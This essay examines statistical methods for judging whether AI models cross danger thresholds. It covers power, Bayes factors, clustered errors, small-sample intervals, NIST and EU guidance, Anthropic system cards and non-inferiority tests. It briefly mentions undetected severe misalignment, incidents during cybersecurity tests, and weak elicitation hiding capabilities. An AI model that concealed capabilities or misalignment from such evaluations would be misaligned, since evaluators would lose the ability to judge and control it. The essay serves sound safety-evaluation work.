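In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the ritual's worst flaw would be that it hides missed dangers. A researcher who has not stated an alternative hypothesis cannot calculate power. Gigerenzer recounts that in 1962 the psychologist Jacob Cohen found that experiments in a leading journal had, on average, only a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. When Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer checked the same journal 24 years later, average power had fallen, and only 2 of 64 researchers mentioned power at all. A safety test with 50% power would pass half the dangerous models, and the evaluators could still truthfully report that they had found no significant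 danger.

With very large samples, the ritual fails in the opposite direction, because almost any difference is statistically significant. The psychologist Niels Waller had the answers of more than 81,000 people to a personality questionnaire. For each of 511 questions, he used a computer to pick at random whether to predict that men or women would score higher, then tested the prediction. Although the predictions had no theory behind them, 46% were confirmed by a significant result. An evaluator who can run an automated test many thousands of times has the same problem. If she tests the hypothesis of "no difference from last year's model", she will almost always find a significant difference, however trivial.

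Many researchers also misunderstand what the ritual produces. Haller and Krauss showed six false statements about a p value of 0.01 to people in six German psychology departments. Every student accepted at least one, as did 80% of those who taught statistics. In *Statistical Rituals*, Gigerenzer (2018) reports similar mistakes among 56% to 97% of researchers, depending on the study.

Official encouragement to use better statistical methods has had limited success. Geoffrey Loftus, who edited the journal *Memory & Cognition* from 1994 to 1997, asked authors to send him graphs with error bars instead of routine tests. The share of articles that relied on the ritual alone fell from 53% under his predecessor to 32%, but rose back to 55% by 2000. Loftus estimated that he had asked for 300 confidence intervals and calculated 100 of them himself. An evaluation institute that adopted the toolbox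 would probably need staff who already knew how to use it.

### Automatic Bayes

Researchers could turn Bayesian statistics into a ritual too. Gigerenzer and Marewski use *Automatic Bayes* to mean applying Bayes's rule without thinking about the problem. In one version, researchers interpret the Bayes factor, which in simple cases is the likelihood ratio, on a fixed scale where anything above 100 counts as "decisive", whatever the context. Gigerenzer and Marewski imagine a journal editor who demands Bayes factors in an approved range instead of p values below 0.05, and they doubt that this would improve anything.

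An evaluator could easily make this mistake. If a model fails all 50 attempts, the ratio of 117 to 1 in favour of "harmless" is "decisive" on the scale. But the model might have succeeded 10% of the time if she had used a better prompt or let it run longer. The calculation doesn't include that possibility unless she adds it.

Gigerenzer and Marewski also criticise a broader view, which they call *Universal Bayes*, that subjective probabilities can or should represent every kind of uncertainty. They note that psychologists have been inconsistent about Bayes's rule. Some accused the participants in their experiments of ignoring prior probabilities, but based this on p values, which do not take prior probabilities into account either.

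### Many tools, or many models?

Someone could accept all of this and still use one theory of inference for everything. She might say that each problem needs its own model, with its own assumptions about the data, the prior and the losses, but not necessarily its own theory.

We can test this reply on a puzzle that Gigerenzer uses. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In this city, 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and a court finds that he identifies colours correctly 80% of the time in similar light. What is the probability that the cab was blue?

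The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman put these numbers into Bayes's rule and got 41%. Their participants typically said 80%, which Tversky and Kahneman considered a mistake. Gigerenzer replied that 80% is also defensible if one initially treats the two colours as equally likely. He added that Neyman-Pearson theory gives answers from 28% to 82%, depending on how the witness's caution changed between the accident and the court's test.

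This shows that a person should think before putting numbers into a formula, but it doesn't show that she needs more than one theory. Both the 41% and the 80% come from Bayes's rule, with priors of 15% and 50%. Bayes's rule can handle the witness's caution as well. Suppose he knew that most cabs were green and was therefore slower to say "blue" on the night. He might then have recognised only 42% of blue cabs, but have mistaken only 3% of green cabs for blue. With the 15% prior, the answer becomes

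0.15 × 0.42 / (0.15 × 0.42 + 0.85 × 0.03) = 0.71.

The three answers differ because the assumptions differ, and the theory is the same throughout.

Gigerenzer sometimes conflates the two claims. In *Mindless statistics*, he argues that inductive inference has no single solution because there is no "uniformly most powerful test", which he takes to mean a method that is best for every problem. Statisticians use the phrase more narrowly, for a test that has the lowest miss rate against every alternative among tests with the same false-alarm rate. Some problems have one, such as testing a 1% success rate against any higher rate. There is generally none for Newton's coins, because the rule that best detects heavy coins is bad at detecting light ones. This is a reason to use different tests within Neyman and Pearson's theory, but not a reason to abandon the theory.

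The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby side with Gigerenzer. In *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?* (1996), they write that the rival theories have "different assumptions and are therefore appropriate to different kinds of problems". They make this claim in their introduction, but their experiments don't test it. They gave Stanford students a medical problem that only 18% of a group at Harvard Medical School had answered correctly in an earlier study. When they described the problem in numbers of people instead of probabilities, 76% of the students got it right. We can learn a good deal from this about how to explain a result to an official, but Bayes's rule gives the right answer with either wording.

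Cosmides and Tooby distinguish Bayes's rule from the Bayesian view of probability. The rule follows from the basic axioms of probability, so every school accepts it. The schools disagree about whether anyone can sensibly give a probability to a single event or hypothesis, such as "this model is dangerous", when there are no frequencies to base it on. Cosmides and Tooby side with the critics of the Bayesian view, because science seeks agreement and readers with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same experiment.

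Gigerenzer's premises therefore rule out using any method mechanically. They rule out relying on a single theory only if the inputs it needs are unavailable for some problems, and if making up those inputs is worse than switching to another theory. Both conditions may well hold for some AI evaluations, but that needs to be argued case by case. The Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley thought they never both hold.

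Relying on judgement also creates a risk that a fixed procedure avoids, which is that people can choose a method after seeing the data to get the verdict they want. With 2 successes in 50, a developer eager to release a model can use Fisher's early convention and report that the result is not significant, while a regulator worried about the same model can use a Neyman-Pearson rule with a threshold of 2 and call it dangerous.

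Gigerenzer illustrates a similar point about hypotheses with a story from the physicist Richard Feynman. A psychologist had noticed that his rats seemed to turn right and left alternately in a maze, and asked Feynman to calculate how likely this was to happen by chance. Feynman told him that "it doesn't make any sense to calculate after the event", because the psychologist had picked out the pattern for being peculiar. The psychologist ran a new experiment, and the pattern did not reappear. For the same reason, an evaluator who uses the toolbox should choose and announce her method before she tests the model.

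### Rules that every school accepts

Kahneman and Tversky thought that Gigerenzer exaggerated how much the experts disagree. Their dispute was about whether ordinary people reason badly, but it also bears on the limits of a toolbox approach. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) accused him of "normative agnosticism", meaning a refusal to call any judgement about a single event wrong. They wrote that a person who gives a 99% probability both to an event and to its opposite has surely made a mistake, whatever statisticians think about the meaning of probability.

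Kahneman and Tversky's best-known example is about Linda, a fictional woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Many people say that she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gigerenzer objected that some statisticians refuse to apply probability to a single person. Kahneman and Tversky replied that the mistake is one of logic, and that people also make it when they bet money.

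They also ran a version that used frequencies, which Gigerenzer considers meaningful, by asking people to imagine 1,000 women like Linda. One group gave a median estimate of between 13 and 20 bank tellers. Another group gave a median estimate of over 50 feminist bank tellers. When people estimated both numbers together, 64% avoided the contradiction. This is good evidence that people make such errors about frequencies too, especially when they don't see the two questions side by side.

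Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, answered that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, so a person who picks the feminist bank teller may have understood the question differently. He also said that most practising statisticians start with the content of a problem, work out their assumptions, and only then build a model. He accused Kahneman and Tversky of starting with a formula and adding the content afterwards. Starting with the content is sensible advice, but a Bayesian could follow it without changing her theory.

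Kahneman and Tversky are right that the schools share some rules. An expert may say that a model has a 10% chance of being able to break into a power company's network, and a 20% chance of being able to break in and then cut off the electricity. Every school would count that as a mistake. But the shared rules don't settle the evaluator's main questions, because they allow a prior of 1% or 50%, and a bar of 2 successes or 3.

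### Sorting by problem, not by subject

Gigerenzer and Marewski don't include subject area among their conditions for using a method. For example, coins and prisms are both physical objects, but Newton needed a sampling scheme only for the coins.

The same holds for AI. Suppose a developer scans users' conversations for attempts to build a weapon and knows from past audits how common such attempts are. This is much like medical screening, so Bayes's rule suits it, whether the weapon is a pathogen or malware. Or suppose an institute gives every new model the same automated test and has decided how much each kind of error matters. Like the metal-plate manufacturer, it can use a Neyman-Pearson rule, whether the test concerns pathogens or malware.

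Risk domains could still matter indirectly. Evaluators can put one model after another through the same simulated network, so in cyber offence they may build up a record good enough to supply a prior. Laboratory trials with volunteers are slow and expensive, so biology may have fewer results to draw on. But a regulator would do better to base its rule about priors on the quality of the record than on the risk domain. A rule that forbade priors in biology and allowed them in cyber offence would wrongly exclude a prior for a multiple-choice biology test that dozens of earlier models had taken, and would allow one for a new kind of cyberattack that no one had tested.

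## What statistics safety evaluators use now

The psychologists Gigerenzer criticized used the same statistical test for every problem, but AI evaluators have more often used none. Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the industry usually prints the best model's score in bold, without necessarily testing whether its lead could be due to chance. The paper is a guide to better statistical practice.

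### Error bars, clusters and power

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set of similar questions, so a model's score on the test estimates its score on the whole set. If the questions are numerous and independent, the average score varies from one sample of questions to another in roughly a bell curve, whatever the distribution of the individual scores. This result, the *central limit theorem*, justifies a 95% interval that extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average.

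Questions are often not independent, though. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong. Miller therefore recommends a *clustered* standard error:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)

Here *n* is the number of questions, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions about the same passage. If the scores within each passage always agree, each passage counts as a single observation. On DROP, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 points to 1.34, so the 9,622 questions were only as informative as about 1,000 independent ones.

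Asking the same question again helps less than asking a new one, because it reduces the randomness in the model's answers but not in the choice of questions. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half, but more repetition can never cut it by more than two-thirds.

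Miller compares two models on the same questions by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and analysing the differences. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the variation cancels out. He shows why this matters with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought scores higher on two of three tests, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and lower on the third by 2.5. But one of the tests it wins is a coding test with only 164 questions, and the other has 250 maths questions, each translated into several languages. Only Galleon's win on the third test is statistically significant.

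Miller also wants evaluators to calculate power before they start. The number of questions needed to detect a difference δ between two models is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *V* / δ²,

where *V* is the variance of the differences. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and power of 80%, *z*₁ is 1.96 and *z*₂ is 0.84. With a variance of 1/9, which Miller considers realistic, an evaluator needs about 969 independent questions to detect a difference of 3 points.

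Miller's advice differs from the null ritual because it requires an evaluator to say how large a difference matters and how often she is willing to miss it, which the psychologists Gigerenzer criticized rarely did. It keeps two parts of the ritual, the 5% level and the null hypothesis of "no difference". That hypothesis suits a buyer choosing between two models, but not an evaluator testing whether one model exceeds a fixed danger threshold.

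Comparing many models also creates more chances for a false positive. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed nine older models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Nine models make 36 pairs, so Chandrahas used Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. After this correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Chandrahas had only the overall scores and could not compare the models question by question. A paired analysis might find fewer non-significant gaps.

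Tested separately, all three gaps would be significant at the 5% level, with p values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. The correction makes sense for someone who wants to trust the whole ranking, but not for someone who only wanted to compare one pair of models.

### Small tests

Miller's intervals rely on large samples, but tests of specialised skills often have only tens or hundreds of questions, because experts have to write them. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known success rates to count how often intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true rate. They drew 100 rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and on smaller tests they did worse.

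That shortfall is an average over all success rates, and the shortfall is much larger for rates near 0 or 1. If a model's true rate is 1%, an interval from 100 attempts contains that rate only about 63% of the time, mainly because the model often fails every attempt and the formula then gives a standard error of zero.

The model that succeeded in 2 of 50 attempts shows how this could mislead a safety evaluator. The central limit theorem gives an interval from −1.4% to 9.4%. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end is worse, because it wrongly appears to rule out the 10% rate the evaluator fears. The Wilson interval, an older formula designed for success rates, runs from 1.1% to 13.5%, almost the same as the Bayesian interval calculated earlier from a uniform prior.

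Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Wilson or a Bayesian interval for a simple test. Whether an evaluator is a frequentist or a Bayesian hardly matters here, as long as she doesn't use a large-sample formula on a small sample.

The choice of method matters more when the questions come in clusters. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small clustered tests, Miller's clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters contained the true rate as often as they should. The comparison somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the distribution it used as its prior. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones.

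If a test draws on very few sources, no formula applied to its results alone can correct for that. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, gave a small maths model sets of 100 problems built from templates, which are problems whose names and numbers can change. The standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 points when each problem had its own template and 9.2 points when all 100 came from 10 templates.

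A textbook formula predicts part of this increase. If each source supplies *m* problems and problems from the same source have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). Here *m* is 10 and ρ is about 0.74, so the factor is about 2.8. The actual factor was about 3.5, because each set with 100 templates included much of the limited supply of templates, so those sets varied less than the formula assumes.

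Qiu also studied SWE-bench Verified, a test made of programming tasks from 12 software projects. With 40 tasks from two projects, 95% intervals that allowed for clustering by project contained the true score 53% of the time. They never did when all 40 tasks came from one project, since the variation between projects can't be estimated from one project. Similarly, twelve runs against AISI's Zero Energy network show little about how the model would perform against other networks.

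Qiu estimates the differences between sources from earlier evaluations and widens the new intervals to match. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for average success rates, but coverage was as low as 76% for the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts. The lower figure is worrying for safety evaluators because an attacker who keeps trying may need only one success.

### Official guidance

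Before calculating an interval, an evaluator has to decide which quantity to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a NIST publication, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all similar questions. Suppose a model always answers the same 16 of 20 questions correctly and always gets the other 4 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with no uncertainty. But as an estimate of its generalized accuracy, 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

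Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks, which covered graduate-level science, difficult reasoning and general knowledge in many languages. They compared three ways of calculating the intervals:

- The simplest method averages the scores and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. It gave intervals that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy.
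- Using several answers to each question, with a formula suited to the chosen kind of accuracy, gave narrower intervals.
- A *generalized linear mixed model* estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. It gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, but needs more assumptions.

Some pairs of AI models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For such a pair, an evaluator could truthfully report either that one model beat the other or that she could not tell them apart.

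The mixed model also shows differences that can't be seen in an average. A group of AI models scored about 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about logical fallacies. They did well on some table questions and badly on others, but were fairly consistent when given the same question again. Their results on the same fallacy question varied more between attempts. Someone who can try repeatedly and recognise a correct answer would therefore gain more from retrying the fallacy questions.

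NIST's *New Report*, which summarises this work, states that there is "no one-size-fits-all formula" and that evaluators must choose a method to suit their goals and data. Gigerenzer holds a similar view, but he bases it on the theory of inference, while NIST bases it on what evaluators want to measure. For a danger threshold, generalized accuracy is usually the better choice, because attackers will not limit themselves to the tasks in the benchmark.

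Other official guidance mostly concerns how to run tests. In January 2026, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft applies only to tests that a computer can run and mark.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes whose ten members include the UK, the US, Japan and the EU, issued guidance called *Best Practice*. It advises evaluators to consider statistical power when they choose the number of questions and attempts. But it doesn't cover the interpretation of results, so it doesn't help evaluators get from a score to a verdict. It also excludes uplift trials, expert assessments and tests of what a model tends to do, and it refers readers elsewhere for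 the problems of evaluating agents that carry out long tasks. These kinds of evidence matter most for many danger thresholds.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring statistics. Developers who follow it must show that their evaluations have *internal validity*, meaning that the results are correct for the test as run and not caused by faults in the method. The Code lists statistical significance and power among the possible signs of this, but doesn't require a particular test or level. It adds that how developers demonstrate internal validity will differ by systemic risk, the Code's term for dangers such as biological weapons and cyber offence. This is true but incomplete, and a developer could wrongly take it to mean one method per risk domain.

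### What one developer reports

Anthropic's recent documents show how one developer does this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, covers a single model released in two versions, with fewer safeguards on Mythos. The table lists the main evidence on biology and AI research. A *bootstrap* interval comes from repeatedly resampling the results.

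| Evidence | Size | Uncertainty reported | Cut-off and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: planning how to acquire a pathogen | 2 tasks | None in the text | Above 0.80; scored 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Biology: virology questions with images | Number of questions not stated | Bootstrap 95% interval | Experts' average of 0.221; scored 0.58 |
| Biology: designing DNA that evades screening | 10 pathogens | Bootstrap 95% interval | All 10 for "low concern"; succeeded with 1 |
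| Biology: modelling and designing RNA | 8 attempts, compared with 57 people | Chart of individual attempts | 75th percentile of people, then the best person; passed the first |
| Biology: predicting whether virus shells will assemble | 8 attempts per condition | Chart of the spread | Score of a specialised protein model; passed |
| Biology and chemistry: experts try to plan an attack with the model | A panel of experts | Chart of individual ratings | None |
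| Biology: scientists plan a defence against a crop disease | 5 teams | None in the text | None |
| AI research: index of general capability | 46 results | 95% interval, 158.2 to 169.0 | None; compared with the past trend |
| AI research: everyday use by Anthropic's staff | Not stated | None | Whether the model could replace research staff |
| AI research: speed of Anthropic's progress | Internal measures, many of them secret | None in the stated reasons | A sustained doubling because of AI |

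Even within biology, Anthropic uses several procedures, comparing the model with an expert average, a percentile of human performance, another computer program or a fixed score. The choice depends on the form of the test, and the methods differ as much within biology as between biology and AI research.

The intervals cover only some of the uncertainty. Anthropic recently updated the software for its virology questions. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 with the old version and 0.55 with the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic says the changes do not reflect meaningful differences in capability, which is probably right, since all these scores are far above the experts' average. But if the cut-off had been 0.57, the update would have changed both verdicts. An interval calculated from one version's results would not account for this.

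The score of 0.81 on a pathogen task is closer to the cut-off, only 0.01 above it. A reader can't tell whether the model would score above the cut-off again without knowing how much the score varies between attempts.

Neither number determined Anthropic's conclusions, however. Anthropic has one biology threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons and a higher one for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones. It says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has crossed the lower threshold, and treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed it to be safe. In the tests for the higher threshold, the model passed the first cut-off on the RNA task and beat the specialised program at predicting virus shells. But Anthropic had described these tests as early indicators, "necessary but insufficient". It concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold because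 it rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature and made badly calibrated estimates. Anthropic still restricted access to some of the model's biology capabilities.

For AI research, Anthropic relies even less on test scores. Recent models had beaten the best human results on many of the company's automated tests, so it did not run them on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its staff's experience working with the model and on whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the speed of the company's progress.

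The doubling criterion at least sets a numerical threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of a later model's system card, cites an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. If this is the same quantity as in Anthropic's criterion, the best estimate is just below the threshold and the upper end is well above it. The verdict then depends on whether Anthropic needs evidence that the model has crossed the threshold or evidence that it hasn't. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed.

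Anthropic handles doubt differently in different domains. In biology, it treated a model that might have crossed the lower threshold as if it had. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation, and Anthropic called the result inconclusive. It noted that the model had targeted simulated people and that the test had probably become too easy to distinguish between strong models. These are good reasons to distrust the score, but they don't show that the model is harmless. A developer may reasonably require less evidence of danger in biology, where a missed danger could kill far more people, but it should say so before testing.

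Evaluators assess the risk of loss of control mostly through written argument. One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to pervade a model's behaviour without the company's knowledge. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. This was a sensible response to the incidents, but it was not based on a significance test. Anthropic kept the "low" estimate in its September system card.

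Many verdicts also depend on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model differs "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 on biological and chemical risks. The EU's Code has a related rule for models that are "similarly safe" to earlier ones.

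A comparison like this saves work, but small differences can add up. Suppose a test has 198 questions, each model answers each question once, and the scores vary as in one of Miller's examples. A new model that is 5 points better than the last will show no significant difference about 82% of the time. Five such releases would add 25 points, although most of the comparisons would probably show no significant difference. A developer can guard against this by also comparing each new model with a fixed older one.

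### No rule for the verdict

Anthropic's evaluations don't follow the null ritual, whatever other faults they may have. Anthropic cites no p value among its reasons for its verdicts on biology and AI research, and it often explains why a test may mislead. One company's documents can't show what the whole industry does. OpenAI also sets no success rate for its Critical level for hacking, but Google DeepMind's researchers describe a more numerical approach.

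Anthropic doesn't state a rule for getting from the evidence to a verdict. It sets cut-offs for several individual tests, but doesn't say which combination of results would mean that a model had crossed the higher biology threshold. So nobody can calculate how often its procedure would miss a dangerous model. The psychologists Gigerenzer describes had a rule, but they couldn't calculate their miss rates either.

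Mowshowitz complains that the process comes down to "vibes". He still thinks it usually leads to good decisions, and he agrees with the biology verdict on the newest model, Mythos 5.2. But he wants Anthropic to say "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". For example, graders estimated that scientists would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Readers can't tell whether an estimate of 30 days would have changed the verdict.

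Anthropic could reply that a mechanical rule would be worse, and Gigerenzer would probably agree. Its higher biology threshold depends on whether a model can stand in for a world-leading specialist, and no success rate on an automated test measures that well. If passing the RNA cut-off had automatically triggered the threshold, the company would have had to ignore the weaknesses that its experts found.

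Evaluators can use judgement and still commit in advance to how they will interpret the results. Anthropic's experts rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The company reports that no expert has yet given any model a 4, and counts this as evidence that Mythos 5.1 is below the threshold. Before the next evaluation, it could say how many experts will take part and how many 4s would change its conclusion.

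## Testing whether a model is below a danger threshold

An evaluator who commits in advance to how she will interpret her results must also choose whether to look for evidence that the model is dangerous or evidence that it isn't. A single test may not provide either.

The model that succeeded in 2 of 50 hacking attempts did not score significantly above a 1% success rate. This doesn't show that its true rate is 1% or lower, just as a non-significant result in one of Fisher's small fertiliser trials didn't show that the fertiliser had no effect. If a non-significant result were enough for release, the best way to get a model approved would be to test it as little as possible. With only 5 attempts, 59% of models with a true success rate of 10% would fail at every attempt and be released.

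Medical researchers know this mistake well. The tutorial *Establishing Equivalence or Non-Inferiority in Clinical Trials* calls it inadmissible to treat a non-significant difference between two treatments as proof that they are equivalent. A tiny trial has almost no chance of detecting a real difference, so the risk of wrongly declaring the treatments similar can reach 95%.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

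The remedy is to make danger the null hypothesis. The evaluator assumes that the true success rate is at least 10% and asks how surprising it would be to see so few successes. She calculates this at exactly 10%, since a higher rate would make the result more surprising still:

P(0, 1 or 2 successes) = 0.005 + 0.029 + 0.078 = 0.112.

This is not significant either. The test has ruled out neither the harmless rate nor the dangerous one, and the exact 90% interval, from 0.7% to 12.1%, includes both. Other results would have been clearer:

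| Successes in 50 | p value if the true rate is 1% | p value if the true rate is 10% | Ruled out at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 10% or more |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.034 | 10% or more |
| 2 | 0.089 | 0.112 | Neither |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.25 | 1% or less |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.43 | 1% or less |

A longer test can rule out both the harmless rate and the dangerous rate. With 4 successes in 100 attempts, the p value is about 0.02 against each, so the true rate is probably between them. The evaluator would then have to decide what to do about a model that is neither harmless nor dangerous by her own definitions.

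### Who has to prove what

A model that succeeds in 2 of 50 attempts fails the test if the developer has to show that it is safe, but passes if the regulator has to show that it is dangerous. In Neyman and Pearson's terms, the first test classifies a model as dangerous at 2 or more successes and misses 3.4% of dangerous models, while the second requires at least 3 successes and misses 11%. The choice of null hypothesis therefore determines which error the test keeps below 5%.

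The European Commission describes the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Developers who sign it may proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, so the burden is on them, and an undecided result should count against release. But the Code gives no statistical standard for that determination. OpenAI accepted a similar burden in 2025, when it treated GPT-5 as having reached the company's High threshold in biology despite lacking definitive evidence.

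It makes sense to ask for evidence of safety because capability tests are often easier than the crimes they are meant to represent. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Righetti's view that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model that can answer questions about biology may be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, provided the evaluators got the model's best performance.

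Testing may not bring out a model's full ability, so the test needs a margin. The Code requires one that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. Shah and colleagues describe developers setting "safety buffers", which trigger a response some months, or some amount of computing power, before a model reaches the threshold. Margins like these require more attempts. If our evaluator tested against 5% to leave a margin, 50 attempts would be too few to clear any model, because a model with a true success rate of 5% has a 7.7% chance of failing them all.

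She could also postpone the verdict. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposal for businesses that adopt AI, sets two thresholds before anyone sees the results and calls for more samples if the confidence interval straddles both. This works well here if she plans it in advance. For example, she could make 50 more attempts whenever the first 50 give exactly 2 successes, and clear the model if the total is 4 or fewer. She would then miss 4.2% of dangerous models, wrongly flag 1.5% of harmless ones, and need the extra attempts for about one model in thirteen. If she instead kept adding attempts until she got a significant result, her real error rates would be higher than the ones she reported.

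### How drug regulators do it

Drug regulators have used reversed null hypotheses for decades. A company with a new drug often can't ethically give some patients a placebo, so it compares the drug with an existing one. In a *non-inferiority* trial, the null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse by at least a stated margin. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) writes this as

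C − T ≥ M,

where C is the effect of the existing drug, T is the effect of the new one and M is the margin. The company has to fix M in advance, and succeeds if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for C − T is below M. The margin can't be zero, because then even an endless trial of two identical drugs would not reliably succeed.

An *equivalence* trial tests whether a difference lies between a lower and an upper limit. For generic drugs, regulators usually require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products to lie within 80% to 125%. A post on a specialist forum, *statistically significant ≠ clinically relevant*, gives the example of a product with a ratio of 85% and an interval from 80.00% to 90.31%. The product differs significantly from the original but still counts as equivalent, because a difference can be real but too small to matter.

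The FDA document covers only whether drugs work, but the same method applies to harm. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) includes trials of "non-inferior safety", which aim to show that a drug does not raise the risk of a side effect by an unacceptable amount. Toxicologists similarly distinguish a "proof of hazard", which starts by assuming that a substance is harmless, from a "proof of safety", which starts by assuming that it is harmful.

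The European draft uses the same 2.5% error rate throughout and accounts for differences between diseases by changing the margin. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin*, which the draft would replace, said that no rule for the margin could cover every clinical situation. This is some evidence against the idea that different risks need different procedures, because drug regulators use one kind of test for both heart disease and infections and set the margin by medical judgement.

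Carelessness can also help a company get the result it wants from a trial of this kind, though it would hurt in an ordinary trial. If patients forget to take their pills, both drugs will seem to do equally little, and the new one will look non-inferior. Regulators say such a trial lacks *assay sensitivity*, the ability to detect a difference if there is one. Poor elicitation can hide a difference between two AI models in the same way, because both may score near zero when badly prompted. A test that is too easy can also hide a difference, because both models score near 100%.

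In medicine, the best protection is a third group that receives a placebo. An AI evaluator can similarly include a model she knows has the capability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends such a "positive control" and notes that laboratories often build one but almost never report how often their test detects the capability in it.

### "Similarly safe" models

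The EU's Code contains something close to a non-inferiority rule. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk if three conditions hold:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on every relevant light-weight benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error".
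- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies as similar does not need an independent external evaluation for that risk, so a wrong finding of similarity also removes a chance to correct the mistake.

The Code doesn't specify how large a negligible margin is. One reading allows any gap within the test's margin of error, which makes a less precise test easier to pass. At success rates around 30%, that margin is about 9 percentage points with 200 tasks per model and about 28 with 20. A more sensible reading is that the developer must show that any increase is negligible, which requires a non-inferiority test. This reading also fits the Code's requirement for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error.

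Suppose the reference model solves 30% of 200 tasks and the new model solves 33% of another 200. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.33 × 0.67/200) = 0.046,

or 4.6 points. The 3-point difference is nowhere near significant, with a p value of 0.52. But the one-sided 95% upper bound is 3 + 1.645 × 4.6, or nearly 11 points. If the regulator had set a margin of 5 points, the developer would not have shown that the models were similar.

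The developer was unlikely to succeed with so few tasks. If both models really had a 30% success rate, it would have had only a 29% chance of meeting the 5-point margin. To raise this to 80%, it would need

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.05² ≈ 1,040

tasks for each model. A margin of 2.5 points would take four times as many.

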